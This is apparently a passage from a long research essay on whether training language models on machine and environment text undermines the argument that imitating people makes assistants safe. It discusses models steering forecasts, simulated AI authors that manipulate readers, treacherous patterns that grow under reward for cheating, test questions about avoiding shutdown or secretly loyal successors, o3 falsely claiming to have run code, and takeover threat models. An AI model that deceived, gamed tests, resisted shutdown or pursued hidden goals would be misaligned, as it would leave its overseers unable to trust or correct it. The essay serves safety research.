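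Developers already train language models on forecasts, mostly in ways that avoid this problem. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) used more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that already had answers, so no forecast made in training could affect the answers. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) instead trains models on events that have not happened yet. Each evening, a model searches the web and forecasts the next day's events, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature. A day later, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the forecasts and updates the model.

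The weather in Dallas does not respond to forecasts, and Han and colleagues report no sign that their models influenced any event. If a newspaper published such forecasts about banks, the system would meet most of the conditions for rewarding influence. The problem might still be limited, because the system scores several forecasts of the same question against a single outcome. If training compares only those forecasts with one another, it rewards whichever came closest to what happened and never compares a day when the newspaper printed a calm forecast with a day when it printed an alarming one. But choosing between versions of the model by their average scores over a month would make that comparison.

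*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a training process that excludes all such feedback, including choosing between saved versions of a model based on their errors after release. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, a separate part of the system selects one using explicit criteria that people can audit. A simpler remedy is to ask for a conditional forecast, such as "5 per cent if you publish a figure below 50 per cent, and 90 per cent otherwise". The newspaper must then choose which figure to publish, and it can consider the depositors' interests.

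Conditional forecasts need their own scoring method, because the newspaper can check only the forecast for the option it takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two or more predictors compete, so that each gains only what the others lose. The paper proves that the predictors then have no incentive to influence which option people choose. In a toy experiment, models also stopped steering events sooner when trained with this competition than when trained without a reward for steering.

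### Guesses that return as context

A language model's predictions can also influence later text without any reader acting on them. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the actual preceding tokens, even if it had assigned higher probability to different ones. When it generates text, each token it samples becomes part of the context for the next. If a model simulating the researcher's computer outputs that `march.csv` has 412 lines, no real file exists to check that number against, and later output has to agree with it.

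A formula for estimating a coin's chance of heads from earlier tosses shows how strong this effect can be. After *h* heads in *t* tosses, the estimate is (1 + *h*) / (2 + *t*). With a real coin, the estimate approaches the true odds as results accumulate. Suppose instead that a model generates each toss itself, using the current estimate as the chance of heads. The estimate starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 if the first toss is heads, and rises to 3/4 if the second is too. The share of heads eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, depending mostly on the first few random draws. This is a valid simulation of a coin whose bias is unknown, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as evidence about a real coin.

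Simulated characters can use the same mechanism. In a generated story, a character might find a book that makes whatever is written in it come true, and write that the war will end tomorrow. If the network continues the story consistently, the war ends the next day. The character doesn't control the network's weights, but its words are now in the context the network predicts from. Likewise, if a simulated engineer writes a plan to a file, the plan will affect what the simulated computer prints when somebody opens the file. The same network then produces both the persona's choices and the environment's responses, which affect each other.

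A small bias in single predictions can matter more in a long simulation. When a coin toss decides which task comes next, many post-trained models lean towards the result that leads to a harmless one. Suppose a model with a similar bias simulates a project with ten turning points, and gives each a 60 per cent chance of going well when the true chance is 50 per cent. The chance that all ten go well rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 6 in 1,000. Anyone who used many such simulations to plan a real project would underestimate its risks.

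Training that rewards a whole generated passage at once can also create an incentive to steer, because an early sentence that makes the rest predictable increases the total score. Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that repeatedly feed a model's answers back to it. Something like this may have happened to the terminal agents of Shrivastava and colleagues, some of which drifted into sessions with predictable, useless output. But the log loss on that output did not directly reward choosing easy commands, so the cause may have been different.

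Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case in which anything a model writes counts as an accurate prediction. If the context makes clear that the model itself is the author, the correct prediction is whatever the model would write next. They regard this mainly as a practical problem, because a model that behaved this way would be of little use.

### Programs that pursue goals

Environment text can contain goals even if no person or language model chose any of it. Suppose a trading program buys 200 shares whenever the price falls below 10 dollars, and the exchange logs each purchase. A program determined the tokens in the log, so they are environment text. They also record a purposeful choice, so a model that learns to predict them is learning from demonstrations. To another trading program, the purchase is just a market event.

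Researchers who build simulators for AI agents often define the environment broadly. Li and colleagues' survey of models that predict environments through text counts human users' replies as part of the environment, along with web pages and terminal output. A world model for a customer-service agent therefore has to predict what an angry customer will demand. The survey also describes a method in which one language model plays the user, the agent and the environment. The method produced over 90,000 artificial steps from a handful of examples, and the same network generated all the observations and actions.

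Some programs' logs reflect a goal more than others. A thermostat that switches on the heating below 19 degrees has at most a very simple goal, and a model can predict its log from a single rule. A chess engine has a clearer one. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but a typical position allows dozens of them, so to predict which one a strong engine will choose, a model has to work out which moves help the engine win. This applies even to networks that learned chess without human games. When they play against themselves, people have chosen almost nothing in the records except the rules and the aim of winning, but the moves are still directed at winning. A language model that learned to predict those moves would play to win if someone connected it to a chess server.

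A model can learn to predict an engine without the Assistant becoming competitive in conversation. Records of AI agents are more likely to affect the Assistant, because in the story experiments it picked up more from characters that resembled it. Such records are already common in training, as in the experiments with terminals and text games. The commands in these records reflect the goals another model was trained to pursue.

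### Text that an AI may have written

A model might imitate an AI with harmful goals even if its training data contains no text by one. Hubinger and colleagues base this argument on how a predictor would infer who wrote a document. They compare pretraining to predicting what a camera will show, with the camera standing for the whole process that turns events into training text. To continue a document well, the model has to estimate what kind of author could have written it. In 1990, the most likely players of an exceptionally good chess game were people, but by 2022 they were almost certainly computers. As AI systems improve, the same becomes true of outstanding research.

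Suppose that AIs write 1 per cent of documents on a difficult problem. People produce a complete solution in one document out of a million, and AIs in one out of a hundred. If a user prompts the model with the opening of a complete solution, the odds that an AI wrote it are

(0.01 × 0.01) : (0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 101 : 1.

For an ordinary document, which people and AIs are equally likely to write, the odds are 1 to 99. Asking for a better answer can therefore change the kind of author the model imitates.

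Predicting what an AI would write is dangerous if that AI would try to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the predictor can cause harm without being superintelligent itself. A human researcher doing their best to write what a malicious superintelligence would write would also be an unsafe adviser.

In one suggestive example, a version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and then completed the sentence "This article was written by" with "an AI writer". When that sentence came before the article, the model completed it with "Sophia" instead. The model may have inferred from the article's text that an AI wrote it. But people may also be more likely to end an article with such a sentence when the author is an AI, and post-training may have encouraged the model to describe itself as an AI.

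An AI author need not be malicious. If most AIs have decent goals, then most of the AI text that a model predicts will reflect those goals. Hubinger and colleagues accept this, but they want to use predictive models to make AI safer, and a method that works only when most AIs are already safe does little to reduce the risk.

They consider several ways to keep the model predicting people. Each has a weakness:

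- Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. Even a little text that slipped through could undermine the lesson, and a capable AI could persuade people to write on its behalf.
- A prompt could describe a world with few AIs, for instance one in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But if the model thinks that a deceptive AI may already exist and could fake the evidence in the prompt, an unlikely story might make it more suspicious.
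- Users could ask only for work that people could plausibly have produced. This is safer, but it gives up the model's most advanced abilities.

The argument applies less directly to everyday chatbots, because their users talk to the Assistant rather than to whichever author best fits the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues were uncertain whether models trained on human feedback still behave like predictors. However, the Assistant is an AI character, and what a model has learned about other AIs may influence how it plays that character.

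Removing human writing from a corpus would therefore not be enough to remove goals from it. The automata that Lee and colleagues used have neither human authors nor goals, but a log of an AI agent at work can be full of goals even if no human wrote it.

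## What this does to the argument from imitation

The imitation-based alignment argument depends on a model acquiring its abilities and its character together. Environment text could separate them, because a model can get better at using computers by predicting output that expresses nobody's character.

In full, the argument has four premises:

1. A language model gets nearly all of its competence from learning to predict text that people wrote.
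2. A model that learns to act by predicting people acquires their dispositions along with their skills.
3. Post-training mostly selects and refines what pretraining taught.
4. Human-like dispositions are safe enough, since very few people would wipe out humanity if they could.

If all four are true, an assistant built on a language model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on purpose.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an optimistic case of this kind in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They argued partly that human values are simple and appear throughout the training data, so a model should learn them long before it is capable enough to be dangerous.

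Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced algorithm trained only to imitate people would very probably not take total control of humanity and then let humanity die out, since no person has ever had such control. They also answer six arguments for the opposite view. One, which they trace to Krueger in 2019, is that a network may find it simpler to learn to pursue a goal flawlessly than to learn people's flawed way of pursuing goals. Their conclusion applies less directly to assistants that have also learned from rewards.

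Marks and colleagues make the most detailed recent case that pretraining supplies human-like characters and that post-training reuses them, but they do not claim that assistants are safe.

### How predictions turn into behaviour

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that would learn as brains do, expects such AI to be ruthless unless someone finds a new way to prevent it. But he also gives a clear account of why imitation may have made language models safer. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior".

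In people, predicting what others do is separate from doing it. Someone watching a skateboarder predicts sights and sounds, but those predictions don't move the watcher's legs. The watcher may take up skateboarding, but only out of some motive, and is less likely to if they despise the skateboarder. In a language model's pretraining, the two are not separate. Learning that the next letter is "a" and learning to write "a" are the same adjustment to its weights, so it copies people without needing any wish to. Byrnes thinks it also picks up human-like desires and habits, because they underlie the behaviour it copies. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) had already described this difference between people and models in terms of belief and desire. Brains keep expecting separate from wanting, but nothing in a language model's basic design separates expecting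 the next token to be "a" from wanting it to be "a".

The same mechanism applies to machine output. Training a model on `412 march.csv`, a line of output from the program `wc`, teaches it to write that line, and so to behave like `wc`. Byrnes remarks that seeing water run off a cliff doesn't make a person want to jump. But a base model given the first half of a waterfall's flow measurements will continue them with values much like the waterfall's own.

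Software around the model normally keeps this behaviour from having any effect. When an agent finishes writing a command, the software stops the model, runs the command and pastes in the real output, so only the model's predictions of commands become actions. The network itself has no such barrier, and text from the wrong source sometimes gets through. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and blamed errors on copying a number by hand from the screen. The model had written what a person might say, although no computer had run the code. In another case, a user's message was only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder from program templates. Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script, apparently because it was predicting a file rather than a conversation.

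### How much of the credit belongs to people

Byrnes estimates that when a current model does something skilful, 99 per cent of the explanation is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances, and 1 per cent is post-training. He supports this with a partly invented example, the chance that a model answers correctly when asked for a difficult proof. The last column of the table converts his figures into bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance.

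| After this stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining accounts for 95 per cent of the total on these figures, which is close enough to the estimate. But the calculation counts everything learned in pretraining as imitation of people. Byrnes acknowledges that the training data includes "data dumps", and a model that predicts a sensor table well is not doing what a person would do in similar circumstances. The 156 bits therefore include an unknown amount learned from environment text.

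Bits are also a poor measure of what shapes a character. Many of the 156 bits rule out gibberish. It takes only about one bit to raise the chance of an honest answer from 50 to 99 per cent, or to lower it from 50 to 25 per cent in favour of lies. The eight bits from post-training could change several dispositions, even if they added little to the model's skill.

Byrnes himself expects reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to weaken the benefit of imitation. Suppose that pretraining leaves a model with 600 patterns of behaviour that are kind and stay kind, 6 that are kind until betrayal would pay, and 394 that are rude or incoherent. Training on pleasant replies removes the 394 but leaves the ratio of 100 to 1, because the remaining two types look alike. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may not preserve that ratio. If the treacherous patterns pass automatic tests often enough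 that their number relative to the reliably kind ones grows by 20 per cent each round, the two types are about equally common after 25 rounds. If the tests reliably catch cheating, the treacherous patterns become relatively rarer instead. Byrnes draws this process as a series of pie charts, but he bases them on theory and on users' reports that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more, so the sizes of the slices are not measurements.

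The example shows that an environment can influence a model in two ways. The model can learn what follows from an action by predicting the environment's text, and the environment can also score actions, which determines which ones training makes more common. An automatic test that passes or fails an agent's program influences the agent in the second way, and it can change the agent's character even if the test's printed output expresses no values.

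### A human character with inhuman knowledge

If much of a model's competence comes from modelling machines and physical processes, premise 1 is false. Premise 2 may still be true, but it then applies only to the part of the model that learned from people. The transfer experiments with automata and terminals make this a real possibility, though they do not measure how large that part is in a finished model.

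A defender can repair the argument by weakening its premise so that only the part of the model that selects actions needs to come from people, since that is where dispositions matter. A human-like persona can then use knowledge of machines as a tool. The model could learn chemistry from instruments and networking from server logs, as long as it learned from people what to do with that knowledge.

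A simple model of choice makes the division precise. Let *c*(*o*) be how bad a persona considers an outcome *o*. The persona then chooses the action *a* with the lowest expected cost,

cost(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *h*, *a*) · *c*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The world model supplies the probabilities and the persona supplies the costs.

Suppose an agent finds the file `march.csv` and can delete it or rename it. The world model gives a 10 per cent chance that somebody will need the file. A careful persona rates losing a needed file as a harm of 100 and the clutter left by renaming as a harm of 1. Deleting has an expected harm of 10 and renaming a harm of 1, so this persona renames the file. If better knowledge of the project lowers the chance to 0.5 per cent, the expected harm of deleting falls to 0.5, and the persona deletes the file even though its values have not changed.

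Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, describes two points at which a persona could affect a reasoning model's decisions. In the example, a robot is trying to reach a coffee machine, but a baby is in the way. A friendly persona would be unlikely to think of kicking the baby aside, and if the idea came up, it would reject the result. Knowing accurately how far the baby would slide doesn't affect either safeguard.

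The repaired argument works only if training on environment text does not change a model's preferences. Language models do not store probabilities and preferences in separate places, and experiments suggest that each can influence the other. Assistants predicted the coin flips they preferred, and student models acquired traits from number sequences that a related model had written. Neither result concerns ordinary machine logs, so the repaired argument may still hold, but nobody has tested whether training on such logs leaves preferences unchanged.

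### The same knowledge in other hands

Even if the assumption holds, neutral knowledge helps any persona. In the example with the file, a careless persona might assign a penalty of only 5 to losing needed data. With the same 10 per cent forecast, deleting then has an expected penalty of 0.5 and renaming has a penalty of 1, so the persona deletes the file. If post-training produces a harmful persona by mistake, that persona can also use all of the model's knowledge about computers.

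Knowledge can equally serve a goal that training created without any persona. Byrnes imagines someone with no social instincts who sees a man queue for ice cream. The onlooker learns that queueing is possible and what it leads to, but wants to join only if they already like ice cream. Knowing what the man feels does not change this. Hunters, for example, use their understanding of animals to catch them. An AI that learned what to want from rewards would be in the onlooker's position, and it would use an accurate model of the world, including people, to get what it wanted.

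Environment text also weakens a reassuring claim that often accompanies the imitation argument, that an imitator can do only what the people it imitates could do. If predicting machine output can take more than human skill, as in Yudkowsky's factoring example, then Cohen and Hutter's point that no person has ever controlled all of humanity is somewhat less reassuring, because no person has had a tool that could foresee the result of any command on any computer. The other half of their case, that few people would want such control, still holds.

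Suppose one in a thousand plans for breaking into a system works. Someone who can try 10 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that works, while an agent that can test 10,000 in an accurate simulation has a chance of more than 99.99 per cent. The simulation makes a malicious agent far more effective, even though it adds no malice itself. Wide search can also cause problems when the persona is decent. Two people who agree about every choice they normally face may disagree sharply about the best of 10,000 unusual options, and human text contains little information about which of those options people would regret.

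### Beyond what people have written

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that a system can become impressively competent only by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. He calls the second method consequentialism and expects it to produce ruthlessness by default. For instance, a system that searches hard enough for ways to avoid a penalty for lying will find ways to avoid getting caught. He sees two possible routes to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Either developers abandon imitation for another kind of AI, or they change language models to draw fully on consequentialism. Both routes would remove the safety that came from imitating people.

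Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment about millions of language models in a sealed virtual world. After the equivalent of thousands of years, someone opens the box, hoping to find new sciences. The models would have had to decide which new ideas to keep. Errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, so he thinks they would have to keep the ideas that worked. Those ideas would gradually displace what the models had learned from people.

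A commenter objected that people would pass this test while keeping their social instincts, so a model that imitated people well enough might also learn from consequences without becoming ruthless. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the process that changes him in between. If he is right, the models can copy the results of human learning without copying what keeps people decent while they learn. This is a claim about how models generalise, and he reports no experiment that tests it.

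The box also shows that environment text and consequentialism are different, since a model can learn from a recording of the virtual world without choosing anything. Byrnes's worry applies once results in that world determine which of the model's ideas and actions are kept.

Bostock reaches a similar conclusion while accepting that personas explain current assistants fairly well. No text describes a real superintelligence with good values, so a model trained past human ability must extrapolate. People who grew wiser over thousands of years would revise their values in some human way. Repeatedly rewarding a model for solving programming and mathematics problems is a different process, and Bostock expects it to lead to different values.

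One reader answered that people who became superintelligent would have no benevolent superintelligence to copy either, so the difficulty is not special to language models. Another expected a model to keep its motives as it became more capable, rather than suddenly start predicting a superintelligence. On that view, the main danger is a persona that always had bad motives and has gained the power to act on them. The disagreement is over whether values that were good enough for human situations stay good enough in new ones. More knowledge of the environment makes this question urgent sooner because it makes more new situations possible.

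### Industrial sensors and borrowed characters

The repaired argument also depends on the model still using human-like characters to select actions after post-training. Marks and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. First, a model that has learned to portray many people pursuing many goals already has a flexible way of acting, so post-training only has to settle the details. Second, post-training is narrow. Nearly all of it consists of conversations, and it rewards behavior that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show. Third, gradient descent is probably more likely to adapt what exists than to build something new. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which reshaped the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

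Evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar forms of encryption, which suggests that post-training mainly draws out existing abilities. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

The argument from narrow training would no longer apply to exceptions such as AI trained on industrial sensor readings or genomic data, or AI that directly controls equipment in hundreds of factories, because outputs like valve settings are not things a helpful person would say. The other two reasons might still hold. Text about earlier AI systems also keeps entering the training data, so later models will have a fuller concept of an AI assistant to build on. Marks and colleagues had not noticed characters becoming less useful for predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training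 grew substantially, but they describe this as an impression.

Unfamiliar data may matter less than unfamiliar decisions. An AI that runs a refinery might adjust thousands of valves a minute in a way no operator could follow. It might also have to decide whether to report a leak that would halt production, which is a choice people have faced and written about. A human-like character could make that decision even if it had no part in setting the valves. The danger that the AI would hide the leak would be greater if training rewarded only output and safety readings, because hiding a leak from the sensors could then be rewarded. Training the AI only to predict the readings would not create that incentive.

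### What models read about AI

Even a model that learned only from human text need not copy an average person's character. The Assistant is an AI, and people have written a great deal about how AIs behave, much of it alarming. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Its post-training probably did not encourage that goal.

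In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such writing. They criticise the assumption that pretraining produces a fairly neutral base on which post-training then imposes values. To test it, they compared four models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of other material. They trained one on ordinary data. For another, they replaced about 9 per cent of the web data to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative writing about intelligent machines and similar beings. They trained the other two on ordinary data plus invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

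The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action, such as avoiding shutdown, that would be useful for many goals. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues wrote the invented documents to match the questions based on articles, and wrote none for those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each base model, in the role of an AI assistant, chose the harmful action.

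| Training data | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra stories of harmful AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Extra stories of well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

A model that answered at random would choose the harmful action 50 per cent of the time, so the 45 and 51 per cent scores may reflect near-random answering as much as bad character. The drop to 9 per cent is much harder to explain by chance, and the similar drop on textbook questions suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions.

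All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra stories of harmful AIs did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily when a model has already been trained on examples of it. Marks and colleagues summarise the study as finding that harmful descriptions produce a more harmful assistant, but after post-training this was true only when Tice and colleagues added the documents late in training.

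Adding good examples late also worked. A model trained on 500 million tokens of them at the very end of base-model training chose harmful actions 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model trained on about ten times as many tokens of them throughout. Models trained on the good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability, and the examples did not prevent emergent misalignment.

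The study used one training run for each model, simple two-option questions and no reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the effect may be different in today's largest assistants. Even so, premise 2 should be revised to add that a model learns what the people who wrote its text expect of an AI, as well as inheriting their dispositions. About 1 per cent of the data was enough to alter what the models learned about those expectations. An assistant's safety may therefore depend less on the share of its training data that people wrote than on how a small part of that data portrays machines. The study did not vary the amount of environment text, but replacing its invented documents with server logs would test whether such logs are disposition-free.

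### Building AI with fewer models of people

Some researchers draw the opposite lesson from the difference between knowledge and character. If knowledge of people makes an AI manipulative, developers could try to build useful AI that knows as little about people as possible.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that safety researchers should put more effort into systems that don't model people. One benefit is that people can check such a system's work independently. Suppose that 10 per cent of an AI's designs are harmful, and that a human reviewer accepts every good design but catches nine in ten harmful ones. The harmful share of accepted designs is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1 per cent. If the AI has learned what reviewers approve of and makes every harmful design look good, the share stays at 10 per cent. Kumar and Garrabrant also worried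 that a slight error in a system that represents human values could be worse than an error in a system that knows nothing about them. They added that modelling people might create unwanted agents inside the system.

The main drawback of a system without a model of people is that it is less useful. It cannot work out what a vague request means, so its users have to specify exactly what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant also recognised that technical tasks carry information about the people who set them. Hospital tables and terminal sessions show how much of that information can reach the system.

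Evan Hubinger described a more specific version, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internals to make sure it was not representing anything else. A model with no information about its trainers could not easily deceive them. It could still design materials or prove theorems, but it would be little help with politics, business or any other work that depends on understanding people.

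STEM AI gives up whatever protection comes from imitating people. If Byrnes is right that human text is the only source of a language model's kindness, a system that learned mathematics through rewards would have none. Its safety would depend on its ignorance of people, and on developers noticing if it learned about them. A model that studies enough physics and computer engineering might work out much about the machine it runs on, and perhaps infer that somebody built it. Learning to predict instrument readings would not by itself give the model a motive to use that knowledge, but rewards for solving problems might.

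*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would know about people without imitating them. One part of the system proposes theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Given a threatening letter, it could try to explain why the letter was written and estimate how likely the writer is to act on it, without writing the next threat. That would break the link Byrnes describes between predicting behaviour and producing it. The system could also act as a guard for an ordinary AI agent, by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

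A Scientist AI could draw on far more evidence than STEM AI, including everything people have written about their own values. But it would not act for itself, so someone else would have to choose what to do with its answers. If a user asked it to rate thousands of plans for taking over a company and then carried out the highest-rated one, the AI would have become part of an agent. The plan would serve the user's preferences even if the AI's forecasts were entirely free of preferences.
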